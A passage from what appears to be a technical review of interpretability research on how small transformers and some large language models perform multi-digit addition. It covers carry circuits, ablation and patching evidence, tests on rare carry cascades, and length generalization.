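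In the second layer, the heads move information from lower columns to the answer positions. One head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, is essential for determining where a carry goes. The last MLP then adds the carried 1. He tested both claims by setting each component's output to zero and sorting the sums by their carry pattern. The table gives the share of hundreds and tens digits that were still right, averaged over the six networks.

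| Carry pattern | Example | Digits that receive a carry | Right without the decision head (hundreds / tens) | Right without the last MLP (hundreds / tens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 = 579 | none | 52% / 31% | 90% / 95% |
| Only the tens generate | 162 + 254 = 416 | hundreds | 100% / 49% | 14% / 99% |
| Only the units generate, tens block | 126 + 357 = 483 | tens | 58% / 100% | 89% / 10% |
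| Units and tens generate | 168 + 257 = 425 | both | 100% / 100% | 14% / 1% |
| Units generate, tens propagate | 146 + 257 = 403 | both | 100% / 100% | 12% / 0% |

Without the last MLP, the digits that need a carry are almost always wrong, and the wrong ones are too low by exactly 1. The other digits are mostly right. Without the decision head, the network always adds the 1 where it belongs but often adds it where it doesn't. The head therefore seems to prevent unnecessary carries. How often these carries appear without the head varies widely from one network to another.

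Errors of exactly 1 are much better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because many kinds of damage to a network can lower accuracy, but few would remove the carry and leave the base sum intact.

With three digits and sums below 1,000, however, a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to 9, which is also the limit of Quirke and Barez's method. Kruthoff's four-digit network is a harder test because some of its sums send a carry through two such columns. It also reached perfect accuracy, though in a single run. Without its last MLP, every digit that needed a carry was too low by 1. Its decision head gives most of its weight to the lower digits that matter for each sum, which it can do because the first layer has already marked which columns generate a carry and which sum to 9.

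### Other settings and a decoder

Kruthoff repeated the analysis with less training data, different MLP sizes and different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two-layer networks trained without weight decay, or on only 10% of the sums, still reached perfect accuracy, but they did not always carry out the same steps in the same parts of the network. Without weight decay, removing the whole last MLP cleanly removed the carries in only one of six runs. In the other five, he had to select the neurons, the units of the MLP's hidden layer, that were more active on sums with a carry. In the original setting, about 86 of the 128 neurons met this criterion, and without them the network never carried but still got every sum that didn't need a carry right. With 1,024 neurons, about 650 met it.

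Some results fit less well. In one network trained on 10% of the sums, information about the next lower column arrived in the first layer instead of the second. In some runs of that setting, removing the selected neurons still left 57% of the carries correct. Three-layer networks had no single decision head. Without the last MLP, they lost most carries but still got 99% of the tens digits right when the two input tens digits summed to 9 and received a carry. The same steps therefore recur in different places, and a researcher who allows more places for a step is more likely to find it in one of them.

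He also trained a two-layer decoder, which, like the network of Quirke and Barez, reads only earlier tokens and writes the answer one digit at a time. The first number's positions can't attend to the second's, so the first layer combines each pair of digits at the second number's positions. The second layer moves the results to the answer positions, where one head again acts as the decision head. With the last MLP removed, the decoder got between 0% and 30% of the carried digits right, depending on the carry pattern, and at least 92% of the others. This separation is less sharp than in the encoder, but the result shows that the method doesn't depend on reading the whole question in both directions.

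### Signs of the circuit in large language models

Kruthoff also looked for this circuit in three pretrained seven-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, which got 33%, 87% and 85% of 1,000 four-digit sums right, respectively. Each had between 164 and 239 heads with at least a partial staircase pattern. He removed pairs of the eight heads that showed the pattern most often until he found a pair that affected accuracy, which fell to 17% in Alpaca, 30% in Llemma and about 35% in Zephyr. In Llemma, from about layer 15 onwards, the internal vectors separated columns with a sum of 10 or more from the rest, and in layer 25 they separated columns that needed a carry from those that didn't.

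He calls this evidence suggestive. The ablations show that two heads matter for addition, but not that they belong to a carry circuit. The separation, like a successful probe, does not show whether the model uses the information.

Later work suggests that models of this size use a simpler method. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was fine-tuned, on three-digit sums. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, a linear probe predicted the units digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy at every layer. The models got the hundreds digit wrong mostly when the tens digits summed to 9, because looking only one column ahead then doesn't settle the carry. The answer 0901 suggests that the one-layer network has the same limit.

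Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a method with this limit would get 97.4% of hundreds digits right, close to the 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. But they treat all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely, although one in ten random digit pairs sums to 9. A method that guesses in those cases should get about 95% right. Mistral's score is close to that figure, and Gemma's is slightly too high for a pure one-column method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) lists several other studies that found rules of thumb instead of a systematic carry in large pretrained models, and attributes this to training data that never required one. The results for small networks trained only on sums are therefore much more secure than their extension to large language models.

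### Comparing the two accounts

In both studies, attention brings together the two digits of a column, the network treats a sum of 9 as a special case, and the MLP combines the column's sum with the carry. The networks differ in where they compute the carry. In the one-layer network, heads can read only the original digits, so the MLP must combine the column's base sum with the evidence from lower columns in a single step. In the two-layer network, heads in the second layer can read column sums computed by the first, so the last MLP mostly just has to add 1.

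The results for one-layer networks are harder to reconcile. Kruthoff found that his networks never grouped sums by whether a digit needed a carry, and concluded that they did not implement the carrying method. Quirke and Barez found that theirs performed carry sub-tasks, although its method was incomplete. Their network had three heads, enough for one per column, while Kruthoff's had two. They also generated new questions throughout training, whereas he used a fixed set of about 150,000. He looked only at the two directions in which the vectors varied most, so a direction with less variation could still have contained the carry.

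### What one or a few networks can show

An ablation experiment can establish how one trained network works, but another network with the same accuracy may work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for a task about names in a sentence, while five retrained versions of the same design each needed two.

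Different networks may also use different mathematics, as earlier work on related tasks suggested. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks trained on abstract group operations, for which all possible solutions of a certain type can be listed. Its main network showed only two of six possible circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar debate about modular addition, where a later study found that different training settings lead to different circuits.

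Even a single network can fit more than one description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) covers networks so small that researchers could check every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions, and in all cases several explanations passed the tests. So even when an adder matches the carrying method, a different method could match equally well. Kruthoff's errors of exactly 1 are more informative than the staircase patterns because they are a more specific prediction, which fewer other methods would share.

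Quirke and Barez checked their explanation on two networks, and Kruthoff mostly used six for each setting. Six networks can show that a method is common, but not that training always produces it. If one training run in ten led to a different method, there would still be about a 50% chance that all six networks used the common one.

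## Circuit analysis of highly accurate adders

A larger set of networks makes it easier to tell the usual result of training from the peculiarities of one run. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) analysed 44 transformers that add, subtract or do both. Their July 2026 revision, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, covers 46. Most have two or three layers with three or four heads each, and they handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits. All were trained on freshly generated questions with extra carry cascades.

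Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions. Thirteen of these only add, two only subtract, and fourteen do both. None of the 29 works on numbers longer than 13 digits. The abstract reports that "most" of the models exceed 99.999% accuracy, which is true but imprecise, since 29 of 46 is 63%. Among the two-layer adders, none of the networks for up to 13 digits made more than three errors per million. The 14-digit network made 199, and the 15-digit network made ten, just missing the cutoff.

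Even a very low error rate is weak evidence that a network handles the longest cascades correctly. In only about three in a million random 13-digit sums does a carry pass through six or more propagating columns. If the test sums were random, a network that got all of these wrong would still count as highly accurate. The argument that these networks have a complete method for carries therefore depends largely on analysis of their internal workings.

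### From labels to answer digits

The method starts from the labels 1, 0 and U for columns that generate, block and propagate a carry. Let $\ell_k$ be the label of column $k$. With the higher column's label on the left, the rule for combining two labels is

$x \circ y = x$ if $x$ is 0 or 1, and $x \circ y = y$ if $x$ is U.

Combining all the labels from column $k$ down to the units gives the resolved carry, which is the actual carry out of that column:

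$r_k = \ell_k \circ \ell_{k-1} \circ \dots \circ \ell_0$.

Because a units column that sums to 9 gets a 0, the resolved carry out of column $k$ is always 0 or 1. It depends only on the highest column at or below $k$ whose digits do not sum to 9. The answer digit is the base sum $(a_k + b_k) \bmod 10$ plus the resolved carry from the next lower column, again modulo 10. The leading digit is the resolved carry out of the highest column.

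| Column | Digits | Base sum | Label | Resolved carry out | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | U ∘ 1 = 1 | 9 + 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | U ∘ U ∘ 1 = 1 | 9 + 1 → 0 |
| 3 | none | – | – | – | 1 |

The table works out 555 + 448, but a network that writes the highest digit first uses its rows from the bottom up. By the time it reaches the equals sign, it needs all three labels and the resolved carry out of column 2, which is the leading 1. For the hundreds digit, it adds the resolved carry out of column 1 to the base sum 9 and writes 0. For the tens digit, it adds the carry out of the units column to the base sum 9 and writes 0 again. No carry enters the units column, so the last digit is the base sum 3.

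Quirke and colleagues describe the approaches they uncovered as novel and distinct from traditional human calculation. The method differs from the one taught in schools, but engineers have long used it in electronic adders. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* explains that the classical circuit merges the labels of neighbouring groups of columns by the same rule. If it merges them in pairs, it needs only four rounds for 16 columns. The finding about transformers is that they learn these labels in training, without anyone building them in.

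### Two earlier guesses

The researchers worked mainly on a five-digit adder with two layers of three heads, and reached this account after rejecting two others. They divide a network into nodes, each of which is one attention head or one MLP at one token position. The five-digit adder uses 36 nodes across nine positions, starting at the second number's hundreds digit. The earlier one-layer adder used 21.

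They first supposed that the larger network performs the same sub-tasks as the one-layer network, only more of them. Each column would then supply two yes-or-no signals, one for making a carry and one for summing to 9. The leading digit would be 1 if column 4 makes a carry, or if it sums to 9 and column 3 makes one, and so on down to the units. They dropped this idea after counting the useful nodes before the first answer digit, because there seemed to be too few to evaluate such a long formula. The three-way label holds the same information as the two signals, so the accepted account differs from the rejected one in how the network encodes it.

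Their other guess was a more efficient method, in which the network would store each column's full sum, from 0 to 18, add the carries, and have every answer digit ready at the equals sign. Experiments ruled this out by showing that the network still computes the base sums as it writes each digit. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this late calculation appears early in training, when it is good enough for easy sums, and that training doesn't replace it later because the loss is already low.

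### Searching every network for the same parts

The evidence for the accepted account comes in two tiers, the broader of which is an automated search. For each sub-task, the researchers specified which question digits a node should read, which answer digit it should affect, which class of questions the network should get wrong without it, and what pattern its outputs should form in a principal component analysis. A program then tested each network's nodes against these descriptions, ablating nodes to see what failed.

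In the 2025 version, the search found the required parts in all fifteen two-layer adders. Each had nodes that compute a base sum and nodes that compute a label for every column, and the label nodes ran early enough to be used for the first answer digit. In the 2026 version, the claim covers the 27 highly accurate networks that can add.

The search shows only that the labels and base sums exist and matter, not that the network combines them correctly in every case, which is the difficult step for long cascades. The fifteen adders included the 14-digit network with 199 errors per million, so a network can have all the parts and still fail more often than the others.

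### Patching

The second tier is activation patching, which Quirke and colleagues applied to four networks in the 2026 version. The 2025 version gives detailed results for the five-digit adder. The researchers found five heads in the first layer that respond to the two digits of one column and signal whether that column makes a carry.

| Token position of the head | Column it reads | Answer columns it affects |
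|---|---|---|
| Second number's hundreds digit | 2 | 5, 4 |
| Second number's tens digit | 1 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second number's units digit | 0 | 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| Equals sign | 3 | 5 |
| Equals sign (another head) | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the leading digit in column 5, these heads affect only answer digits at least two columns above the one they read. The carry from the next lower column has another source. When the network writes the hundreds digit, a head rereads the tens digits and recomputes their carry. The network uses the early information about the units only if the tens digits alone don't determine the carry. Patching showed that it doesn't reuse the carry it has already resolved, although it could. Quirke and colleagues attribute this duplication to the order of learning. In their account, the network first learns to read the next column directly, because that is enough for most sums, and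 later learns to use the early labels to correct the remaining cases.

Principal component analysis also supports the labels. For several heads, the outputs fall into three clusters that match 0, 1 and U. The outputs of two heads that read the units digits fall into two clusters instead. The paper left open in 2025 whether these heads signal two states or three. The method requires only two, because the units column never gets a U.

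The patching results give weaker evidence about how the labels combine. According to the paper on the five-digit adder, the head and MLP at the second number's units digit already merge the labels of columns 1 and 0, and one of the heads at the equals sign, with its MLP, merges the labels of four columns. But the reported findings show only that each node reads one column's digits, reacts to that column's carry and affects the expected answer digits. The network's design also limits what these nodes can merge, because a first-layer head reads only tokens and their positions and so cannot pick up a label that the same layer computed at an earlier token. The network has to merge labels from different tokens in the second layer.

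The 2026 version adds two tests of the method as a whole. In one, Quirke and colleagues disabled all but 48 of a network's 152 nodes. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 nodes were chosen at random. The total of 152 is consistent with a five-digit adder that puts a sign before the answer, since that format has 19 tokens and each token has eight nodes (three heads and an MLP in each of two layers).

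This is better evidence than removing nodes one at a time, because the chosen nodes have to produce the answers by themselves. But the random set is a weak baseline. If a network needs just six particular nodes to write its six answer digits, a random choice of 48 out of 152 will include all six less than once in a thousand draws. A score of 0.94 on random questions also would not prove that the 48 nodes can handle cascades, since the one-layer network gets 98.7% of random sums right but fails on longer cascades.

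The other test concerns the combiner, the part of the network that turns labels into a carry. Its output switches abruptly between no carry and carry instead of rising gradually with the input. A rule with two possible outcomes should behave this way. If the combiner passed on a blend of evidence from several columns, its output would change gradually, and its errors would be concentrated in sums where the evidence was mixed.

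### What differs from network to network

Networks that use the same labels and base sums differ in which heads compute them. Some, like the five-digit adder, use two heads per column to compute the base sum, and others use one. Some have a separate signal for a carry made in the next lower column, and others have dropped it and rely on the label alone.

Networks also differ in when they label the columns. The five-digit adder labels columns 2, 1 and 0 as it reads the second number, and columns 3 and 4 at the equals sign. One six-digit adder, which writes a plus sign before its answer, labels the units column at the equals sign and the two highest columns at the plus sign. It also labels the tens column twice, at different tokens. The method works with any order, as long as the network has all the labels before it writes the first digit.

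Four six-digit adders of the same shape used 28, 29, 31 and 35 attention-head nodes, but all used 17 MLP nodes. Longer training can remove some of the unneeded head nodes. A five-digit adder trained for 15,000 steps used 30 head nodes, while one trained from the same seed for 40,000 steps used 22. Neither made an error in a million questions, so the eight extra nodes were not needed for accuracy.

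In all the adders and mixed networks that Quirke and colleagues studied, a node before the equals sign typically computes something used for several answer digits. After the equals sign, all the nodes at a token help compute the one digit that the network is about to output.

### Subtraction and networks that do both

Subtraction replaces the carry with a borrow. A column must borrow from the next higher one if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit, but not if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right does, so equal digits act like a sum of 9 in addition. In 1000 − 1, the units column borrows, the tens and hundreds have equal digits and pass the borrow on, and the answer is 0999.

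When the second number is larger, as in 325 − 456, the networks subtract the first number from the second and put a minus sign before the result, giving −131. The labels then swap meanings, because a column now borrows if the first number's digit is larger. The network has to write the sign before any digit, and the sign depends on the highest column whose digits differ. This is nearly the same problem as predicting the leading digit of a sum. A network can find the sign from the borrow labels, since the first number is smaller exactly when a borrow leaves the highest column, or it can compare the digits directly. Quirke and colleagues found both calculations in all their mixed networks, usually in the same nodes, and disrupting the comparison flipped the sign of the answer. The networks also use a cruder cue, favouring a positive answer as soon as they read an 8 or a 9 as the first digit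 of the question, although this is sometimes wrong.

Many nodes serve more than one operation. The researchers initialized some mixed networks by copying a trained adder's weights into the first two layers and first three heads, then trained them on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one such network, 48 of the 96 useful nodes came from the adder. After training, 42 of these helped with addition, 40 with subtractions with a positive answer, and 29 with those with a negative one. Quirke and colleagues attribute the overlap to the similarity of the tasks. The base sum and the two base differences each assign one digit to each of the 100 possible digit pairs, so one head can supply the information for all three.

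A node that reads only the digits cannot determine which result the question calls for. The researchers hypothesize that such nodes put all three results into the residual stream and an MLP later picks one. In support, they found that at the tokens where the network writes the answer's digits, some heads attend to the operation sign and the answer's sign. This attention pattern shows that the information needed for the choice is available, but not that the MLP makes the choice this way.

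They also report that starting from an adder improves subtraction, but their error counts do not consistently support this. Per million ten-digit subtractions, the network trained from scratch made 7 errors if started from an adder and 295 if not. The corresponding counts are 1,196 and 7 for eight digits, and 1,120 and 13 for eleven digits. With one run of each kind at these lengths, the differences could easily come from the seed. Stronger attempts to preserve the adder did not help. When the researchers restored both its heads and its MLPs every 100 training steps, a six-digit network made 3,120 subtraction errors per million.

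### How many independent cases

The study's stated limits include its use of single seeds. In the error tables, the six-digit adders are the only two-layer models trained with more than one seed, so the effect of length can't be separated from chance differences between runs. The 14-digit adder may have done worse than the 15-digit one because of its seed or because it trained for 60,000 steps instead of 80,000.

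Counting 27 networks with the same method also overstates the number of independent observations. Ten of the fourteen accurate mixed networks started from the weights of an adder, so they show that the method survives further training on subtraction, but they did not learn it independently. The other four mixed networks and the thirteen adders were trained from scratch, though two pairs of those adders share a length and a seed and differ only in how long they trained. That leaves about fifteen separate starts, still many more than the two networks that Quirke and Barez examined. All of them used one style of training, with every digit as its own token and extra cascades in the training data.

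The paper also acknowledges that a search based on ablation can miss nodes that duplicate each other's work. This is a real possibility in networks that compute the tens label twice. The missing 0.06 in the sufficiency test could come from such nodes, or from the damage that disabling 104 nodes does to the rest.

### The missing selection step

A more important gap concerns the longest cascades. The method's formula combines labels one after another, and the 2025 version describes this as a chain running up from the units column. A two-layer network cannot carry out a long chain across its tokens before it writes the first digit, because the second layer can read what the first layer computed at earlier tokens, but no third layer can read the second layer's results. A 13-digit adder therefore has to resolve up to 13 labels almost at once.

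A stored table would be impractical, because twelve columns with three possible labels and a units column with two allow about a million combinations. A weighted sum would work. If a label of 1 counts as +1, a label of 0 as −1 and U as 0, and the weight doubles from each column to the next higher one, the total is positive exactly when a carry comes out. For 555 + 448 the total is 4 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 = 1, and for 555 + 444 it is −1. But 13 columns would need weights from 1 to 4,096, and Liu's small networks already had trouble learning weights in the ratio 1:10:100. Alternatively, a head could put nearly all its attention on the deciding column, the highest one whose label is not U, and copy that label. This would work for any number of columns, as long as the head could reliably select the right one.

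Quirke and colleagues state that they have not shown any head to do this. The combiner's step-like response is compatible with a selecting head, but also with a weighted sum and a sharp threshold. So their evidence is strong for the labels and the final digits, but thin for the step between them, which sets these networks apart from the one-layer adder.

Kruthoff's decision head is the closest thing to a selecting head in the work on small adders. In his three-digit networks, sums that need a carry in a given column form a separate group after the second layer's attention. The groups merged when he removed the decision head but stayed separate when he removed the layer's other head. However, his encoders read the question in both directions, and their cascades pass through at most two columns. Patching could test whether a 13-digit adder uses such a head. A researcher could move the deciding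 column in otherwise similar sums and check whether one head's attention follows it, and whether copying that head's output also transfers the leading digit.

Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models. Baeumel and colleagues found that those models use a one-column lookahead, and such a lookahead would not need a chain of labels.

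## Tests on rare carry patterns

Anyone can test whether a network resolves long carry cascades, without inspecting its internals, by giving it sums that contain them and counting the wrong answers. These sums must be specially chosen because long cascades are rare in random sums.

### How often cascades occur

Consider one column in a sum of random digits. It receives a carry from the next lower column if that column generates one, which has a probability of 0.45. It receives one from two columns lower if the next column propagates and the one after it generates, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. In general, the chance that a carry arrives from exactly $j$ columns lower, after crossing $j-1$ propagating columns, is

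$0.45 \times 0.1^{\,j-1}$,

provided there are that many lower columns. The terms add up to 0.5, so a column high up in a long number receives a carry half the time, and nine in ten of those carries come from the next column. A method that checks only the next column therefore gets about 95% of single digits right.

The probability for a whole question also depends on the number of places where a cascade can start. A carry crosses at least $m$ propagating columns when a generating column has $m$ propagating columns directly above it. This pattern can start in $n-m$ places in an $n$-digit sum, so the probability that a random sum contains it is close to $(n-m) \times 0.45 \times 0.1^m$, or slightly less if the sum is long enough to contain the pattern twice. The table gives the expected number of such sums in a million random questions.

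| Propagating columns crossed | Five-digit sums | Ten-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 174,000 | 351,000 |
| 2 or more | 13,500 | 35,700 |
| 3 or more | 900 | 3,150 |
| 4 or more | 45 | 270 |
| 6 or more | none possible | 1.8 |
| 9 | none possible | 0.00045 |

Quirke and colleagues report that the "deepest-cascade class" makes up about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit questions. That matches the row for four or more columns, so the class probably includes all of these cascades. A carry that crosses all nine higher columns, as in 5555555555 + 4444444448, occurs only about once in 2.2 billion random sums. A ten-digit adder that failed on every cascade through three or more columns would still get 99.7% of random sums right, enough to meet AdderBoard's 99% threshold.

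### Where the one-layer adder fails

For the answer digits that Quirke and Barez explained in full, their one-layer adder checks only the two next lower columns, so it should fail when a generating column is followed by two propagating ones. The generating column can be the units, tens or hundreds, and a single sum can't contain two of these patterns, so the expected error rate on random questions is

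$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.01 = 1.35\%$.

This figure is estimated from the digit frequencies and is not reported by Quirke and Barez. Quirke and colleagues give this network's accuracy as 99%. Their own one-layer version got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26% (95% confidence interval 1.24% to 1.28%). The estimate is slightly too high.

The estimate applies the two-column method to every digit, so the agreement is less straightforward than it looks. Cascades that start in the tens or hundreds cause errors only in the two highest answer digits, where the network uses another method that Quirke and Barez did not work out. If that method never failed, only cascades that start in the units would cause errors, and the rate would be 0.45%. The later network's error rate is almost three times as high, so it probably gets the highest digits wrong too. The original network may have been better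 at them, since its final training loss was below 0.001 for each. Its loss was highest for the tens digit, at 0.046, which a limit on lookahead cannot explain because that digit depends only on its own column and the units.

The failures on particular sums also fit the two-column method only in part. As Quirke and Barez predicted, their network has high loss on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry crosses two propagating columns. But Quirke and colleagues report the wrong answer 0901 for 555 + 446, which fits a method that reads only the next column. Such a method would fail whenever a carry crosses one or more propagating columns, which happens in 17.4% of random five-digit sums. That is almost 14 times the error rate they measured, so their network must get most of these sums right, and 0901 can't be typical of how it handles columns that sum to 9.

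### Enriched training data and a second layer

A shortage of cascades in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because Quirke and Barez had already made them more frequent. Quirke and colleagues enrich the data more heavily, leaving 40% of the training questions random and altering the other 60% to include more rare cases. For addition, they pick one of the two numbers and change a random subset of its digits so that those columns sum to 9.

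The effect depends on how many digits the program changes. If each column has a 50% chance of being altered, 55% of the columns in an enriched question propagate. A carry then crosses two or more such columns in about 20% of enriched five-digit questions and about 13% of the whole training mix, compared with 1.35% of random questions. Many of the altered columns receive no carry from below, so the network also gets practice on sums like 555 + 444, where a run of 9s must stay unchanged.

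They also enriched the subtraction data with more negative answers, on which an early network did worse. They raised the share of six-digit questions with two identical numbers from 0.0001% to 0.6%, because that network had answered −000000 instead of +000000.

More cascade examples made the one-layer network learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Using four or five attention heads instead of three did not lower it either. Quirke and colleagues also replaced the equals sign with the word "equals", written as several tokens, to give the network more steps before its first answer digit. In another run, they put a plus sign before the answer. Neither change helped, nor did using two layers of two heads. The smallest network that reduced the loss substantially had two layers of three heads.

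With that design, a two-layer five-digit adder trained for 15,000 steps made no errors on a million questions. The one-layer network that made 12,621 errors had trained for 30,000 steps. If the test questions were random, a carry passed through three or more propagating columns in about 900 of them, and through all four in about 45. The two-layer network's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it handles carry cascades of every possible length in five-digit sums.

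With longer numbers, the longest cascades are rare enough to affect training as well as testing. Quirke and colleagues trained their ten-digit adder for 40,000 steps of 64 questions, about 2.6 million questions in total. Without enrichment, the chance that even one question included a carry through seven or more columns would be about 30%, so the network would have had to extend a method learned on shorter cascades.

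These results do not show whether enrichment is necessary for two-layer networks. Testing that would require comparing two-layer networks trained with and without it. Kruthoff's two-layer networks learned three-digit addition perfectly from a fixed set of random sums, but a carry in those sums could cross at most one propagating column.

### Shifted tests on two, three and four numbers

A carry can reach 2 when three numbers are added and 3 when four are added. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks with about 10.6 million parameters on sums of two, three or four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999. The networks wrote the answer with the units digit first. The researchers chose saved versions of the networks that got more than 97% of ordinary test questions right, and tested these on three special sets of questions.

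The hard-carry set contains three-digit numbers that produce the largest possible carry in every column, as in 999 + 999 = 1998. In the same-prefix set, the numbers share their hundreds and tens digits, as in 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260. In the edge-result set, the sum lies within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, as in 890 + 109 = 999 or 928 + 724 + 349 = 2001.

| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
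|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Same prefix | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Edge result | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

For sums of two numbers, only the edge-result set is a serious test of cascades. In the same-prefix set, the two numbers share the same tens digit and the same hundreds digit. Equal digits have an even sum, so they can't add up to 9, and neither column can propagate a carry. The hard-carry set has plenty of carries but few long cascades. If it samples evenly from all qualifying sums, all three columns generate their own carry in about 70% of its questions.

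The edge-result set contains sums such as 456 + 544 = 1000, where a carry starts in the units and crosses both higher columns. About 80% of pairs that add up to 1000, 1001 or 1002 have this pattern. In pairs that add up to 999, all three columns sum to 9 and there is no carry, so the set also tests whether a network carries when it shouldn't. The two-number network made errors about a hundred times as often on this set as on the other two. Random questions would hardly reveal the problem, because only about 0.5% of random pairs add up to a number from 998 to 1002. Getting all of those wrong would lower the network's accuracy on random questions by only half a percentage point.

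These errors can't have the same cause as those of the one-layer adder, because a network that writes the units first doesn't need to look ahead. Part of the 2% error rate may arise because Zhao and colleagues, by default, draw each digit at random from a slightly sharpened version of the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable digit. If the network gave wrong digits a small probability at each 9, it would sometimes write one even when the right digit was the most probable.

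The scores fall as the number of addends rises, but this is hard to interpret without each network's accuracy on ordinary questions. The score of 97.07% on same-prefix sums of four numbers could be no worse than that network's usual accuracy, since a network needed only 97% to be chosen. The scores near 95% on the other two sets are at least about two points below usual accuracy.

### Language models that look one column ahead

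Baeumel and colleagues tested whether Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B look only one column ahead by giving them five sets of 100 three-digit sums, with a different carry pattern in each set.

| Carry pattern | Example | Does the tens column alone settle the hundreds digit? |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | yes |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | yes |
| Carry from the units crosses the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | no |
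| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | yes |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | no |

Both models did well where the tens digits alone determine the carry into the hundreds column, and struggled in the two sets where the tens digits sum to 9. The last set is a control, because a model that never carried out of a 9 would get all of its sums right and fail only on sums such as 246 + 155. The models' trouble with both sets looks more like guessing than a fixed rule.

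Llama-3-8B is harder to test because it writes three digits as one token, so it must resolve any cascade within those digits in a single step. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which it writes as two tokens. It did well when the hundreds column generated a carry into the thousands. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry started in the tens and crossed the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. So the limit on lookahead appeared at the boundary between the two tokens.

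Baeumel and colleagues then extended the test to as many as eleven numbers. With four numbers, the carry into the tens can be anything from 0 to 3, so the tens digits alone don't determine the carry into the hundreds when they add up to 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. The researchers assumed that a model picks at random between the two possible carries in these cases. This predicts 87.8% accuracy for the hundreds digit, and such predictions closely match how often Gemma and Mistral get the first answer digit right. For eight to eleven numbers, the models did somewhat worse than predicted.

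The match is weaker evidence for a one-column lookahead than it seems. As with two numbers, the calculation treats every possible column sum as equally likely. But four random digits add up to one of the ambiguous totals 30% of the time, so guessing the carry at random in those cases would give 85%. A model with the same information could reach about 95% by always choosing the more likely carry. If the tens add up to 9, for example, any carry from the units will push the total to 10 or more, and with four numbers the units produce a carry 93% of the time. The prediction is therefore not the upper limit on accuracy that Baeumel and colleagues take it to be, and a model that scored 90% on four numbers could still be looking only one column ahead. The five sets of two-number sums are better evidence, because they show which sums go wrong.

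### Designing a test and interpreting the result

A good test sorts its questions by how many propagating columns the carry crosses. Quirke and Barez grouped all sums that pass a carry through a 9 into one category when they reported training loss. That category had the lowest loss of their three, below 0.001, although they found high loss on longer cascades. They say the losses for these categories are not very informative because the categories occur at such different rates. They also wrote more than a hundred test questions by hand and kept them out of training. These questions separate simple cases such as 25 + 79 from cascades such as 81818 + 18182, where the carry crosses four columns.

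*NCPU* (2026) applies the same idea to a neural cellular automaton trained to add eight-bit binary numbers. The automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same learned rule. The test combines 128 random questions with worst-case carry chains and groups the answer bits by the length of the carry chain that ends at each bit. In binary, half of all digit pairs propagate an incoming carry, so random questions test cascades far more than they do in decimal.

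Each cascade should also have a counterpart in which the starting column does not carry, such as 555 + 444 for 555 + 448. Without it, a network that always carried out of columns that sum to 9 could pass. The digits in those columns should vary, because 4 + 5 and 0 + 9 are different inputs to the network, and a test with only 4s and 5s could miss errors on other pairs. Whoever writes the test should choose the questions independently of the program that enriched the training data, or the test may repeat that program's patterns.

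A perfect score is weaker evidence when a group has fewer questions. By the method that Quirke and colleagues use, no errors in a million questions means an error rate below about 3.7 in a million, with 95% confidence. With no errors in 100 questions, the error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A complete test of the longest cascades in five-digit sums is practical, since only 450,000 of the ten billion questions send a carry from the units through all four higher columns. Ten-digit sums have 45 billion such questions, so a test can only sample them. Numbers longer than any in training need separate tests.

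A network that fails on carry cascades lacks a complete method, but the failure alone doesn't show whether the cause is the architecture, the training data or the way the network writes answers. Passing rules out methods that look ahead fewer columns than the longest cascade tested. It doesn't identify the method the network uses, because all correct methods give the same answers.

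## Tests on numbers longer than those in training

A transformer trained on numbers of up to ten digits may add ten-digit numbers correctly every time and still get almost every eleven-digit sum wrong. People who add on paper can handle the extra digit because the method is the same in every column. Getting correct answers on numbers longer than any in training is called length generalization. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to achieve it, mostly for addition.

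### How one more digit breaks a network

A network reads an addition problem as a single row of tokens, so it has to work out from their positions which digits belong to the same column. When ten-digit numbers are written highest digit first, the two digits of a column are always 11 tokens apart. With eleven-digit numbers they are 12 tokens apart, so an attention head that learned to look 11 tokens back reads the wrong column. Token 22, which was the equals sign, becomes the second number's tens digit, and the answer ends at token 36 instead of token 33. Many networks also use absolute position codes, which are separate learned vectors for each position. Training on ten-digit numbers never uses the vectors for tokens 34 to 36, so they still hold their random starting values.

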